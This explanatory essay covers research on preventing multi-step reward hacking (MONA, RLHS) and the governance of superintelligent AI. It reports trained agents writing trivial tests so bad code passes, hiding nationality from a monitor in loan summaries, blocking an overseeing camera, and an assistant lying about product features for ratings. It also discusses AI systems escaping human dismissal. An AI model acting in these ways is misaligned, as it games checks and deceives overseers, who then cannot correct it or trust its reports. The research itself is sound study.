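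MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high reward for bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues created three tasks in which an agent could do this, and used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very simple tests, then poor programs that passed them | Scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones |
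| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new version | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it | Decided about as well as possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the game | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while an applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an otherwise identical English one each earned $355 a year more than she spent. The model's summaries presented these finances favourably for the Welsh applicant and as a cause for concern for the English one, but neither mentioned nationality. A monitor that searched for mentions of nationality missed the difference.

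The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention it.

Another experiment showed why the overseer must not see the results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model decide each loan, then rewarded the summary according to that decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

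MONA does not prevent reward hacking in a single step. A chatbot can still earn a high rating for one flattering answer, and a programming model can write code that detects the tests and returns the expected results. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers could also undo MONA's benefit by accident if they kept whichever copy of a system performed best later. MONA can also make a system perform worse. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that top players first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot check, but do not think most current systems need it.

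The tests were small. The coding and loan tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers had to tell the model to write bad code so that training would have something to improve.

Later work suggests that a good overseer is hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined published data from the camera task, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Those results relied on an overseer with perfect foresight, so Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have needed more training. Because the agent rarely succeeded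 at anything, its results are also weak evidence that the overseer would stop a capable agent from cheating.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues propose letting people see the results of an AI's advice before they rate it. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. They trained a shopping assistant whose simulated customers relied on it to describe the products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by what she paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

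When customers rated the assistant immediately, their ratings rose during training but their scores fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K screen a customer wanted. When customers saw a simulation of what they would get before rating the assistant, both ratings and scores rose. Liang and colleagues also found that the method improved real people's satisfaction and results in an online study.

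The simulation did not depend on the assistant's answer, so the assistant could not improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. Farquhar and colleagues still warn against judging by results, because a system might plan several steps ahead to influence those results. Showing people results reduces the reward for a single lie, while MONA reduces the reward for a multi-step scheme.

### Whether to close a popular hospital

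The timing of approval could decide whether an AI administrator closes a popular but failing hospital. Suppose a town's hospital treats 2,000 seriously ill patients a year, and 100 of them die. If all 2,000 went to a larger hospital 40 minutes away, 60 would die, plus another 15 because of the longer journey. Closing the local hospital would therefore save 25 lives a year.

Half of the residents approve of the administrator and will continue to if the hospital stays open. If it closes, approval will fall to 20%, then rise steadily to 60% over ten years as the results become clear. Before any decision, 30% of residents support closure, but 65% of a panel supports it after studying the records for a week.

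| Whose judgement counts, and when | Closing | Keeping it open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, before the decision | 30% | 70% | Keep open |
| The panel, before the decision | 65% | 35% | Close |
| Residents, just afterwards | 20% | 50% | Keep open |
| Residents, ten years later | 60% | 50% | Close |
| Residents, on average over the ten years | 40% | 50% | Keep open |

Asking people beforehand lets them correct the administrator. Residents might know that the road to the larger hospital floods every winter, so longer journeys would kill 50 people a year instead of 15. Closure would then cause a net ten deaths a year. But people asked beforehand must rely on forecasts, which the administrator may have written.

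Approval just after the decision is the worst guide of the three. Residents have felt the loss but have not yet seen the benefits, and a new clinic opened the same week might affect their answers more than the closure did.

After ten years there would be real results, but residents might not know about them. The 400 people saved by better treatment could not tell that they would have died in the old hospital. The families of the 150 who died because of the longer journey might well blame the closure. Approval would probably reach 60% only if someone published a fair comparison. The administrator would also have had ten years to influence the records and residents' opinions.

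Hibbard's later version would probably close the hospital, since it predicts long-term happiness and treats death as the worst outcome. It could do so against most residents' wishes, because it uses those wishes mainly as evidence of what will make residents happy.

An approval-directed administrator would keep the hospital open if its overseer were the average resident and close it if its overseer were the panel. In either case, it would gain nothing by quietly turning residents against the hospital beforehand, unless the overseer would approve of that.

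With MONA, the overseer would separately judge each step, such as choosing how to measure deaths, writing the report and recommending a decision. The administrator would have no incentive to choose a measure just because it would make a later recommendation look good, as the programming agent did with its tests. But it could still earn approval for a misleading report. Liang and colleagues' method could help by showing the panel a simulated ten years under each option, as long as the administrator could not influence the simulation.

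MONA would not base the administrator's reward on the actual results after ten years, but the town could still use those results to decide whether to keep the administrator.

### When people cannot dismiss the system

That decision would mean little if the town could not enforce it. According to one argument, superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Democracy depends on a balance of power in which no person or group can defeat everyone else, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat everyone else. If a legislature ordered a government agency to hand over such a system, the agency could refuse, and neither the police nor the army could make it comply. Elections would continue only as long as the system's controllers allowed them.

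One reply is that AI may improve slowly and remain in many hands. The balance could then survive if no new system could defeat all the existing ones together. But the most advanced models need expensive computers, and giving more people access to them also makes misuse easier.

Another reply is that the superintelligence could protect democracy by refusing orders to abolish it. It would then have to resist some attempts to change its goals, so any mistake in its idea of democracy might be impossible to correct. It might also prevent people from adopting a better form of government. The argument for default dictatorship is strongest if one system gains a decisive lead, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

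Approval would still have some value even if people could not dismiss the government. A superintelligent government that cared what people thought could learn from their complaints which services were failing. It could even ask most of humanity for its opinion by phone, although the answers would depend on how it worded the questions. But people would have no remedy if it stopped listening. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares training AI on human approval to the incentives at China's late Qin court, because both reward advisers for telling the person in charge agreeable things instead of true ones. Unlike people under such a government, a ruler who dislikes the advice can replace the adviser.

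Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold even limited authority. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. Legislatures already give power to experts, such as central bankers, but they can follow what the experts are doing and take the power back. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds serious failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting what the system may decide and by withstanding stress. The other two failures are that citizens could not understand the reasons for the system's decisions and would live under a power they could not control.

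The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whose work Rost draws, holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. On this view, people under a superintelligent ruler with 95% approval would not be free unless they could also challenge and control it. Someone who cares only about results might accept a benevolent ruler anyway. Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers some support for this position, since it allows people to follow an expert whose reasoning they don't understand if the expert has a good record. But they must be able to check that record independently, so the town in the hospital case would need its own count of deaths.

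Consent also has to be ongoing. If citizens voted once to put an AI in charge, and new voters replaced 2% of the electorate each year, after 25 years half of the electorate would never have voted on the question. Christiano's approval-directed agent could even replace its overseer if the current overseer approved, so one careless or manipulated decision could give away the right to make later decisions.

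Rost's framework includes a practical condition for continuing consent, though it is not a voting system. Identifiable human institutions must have both the authority and the ability to override or dissolve the arrangement. A city could meet the requirement for authority by holding a vote every year on whether to renew its AI administrator's mandate. To meet the requirement for ability, it would also have to keep enough trained staff to run the buses, pay the nurses and count the votes without the AI.
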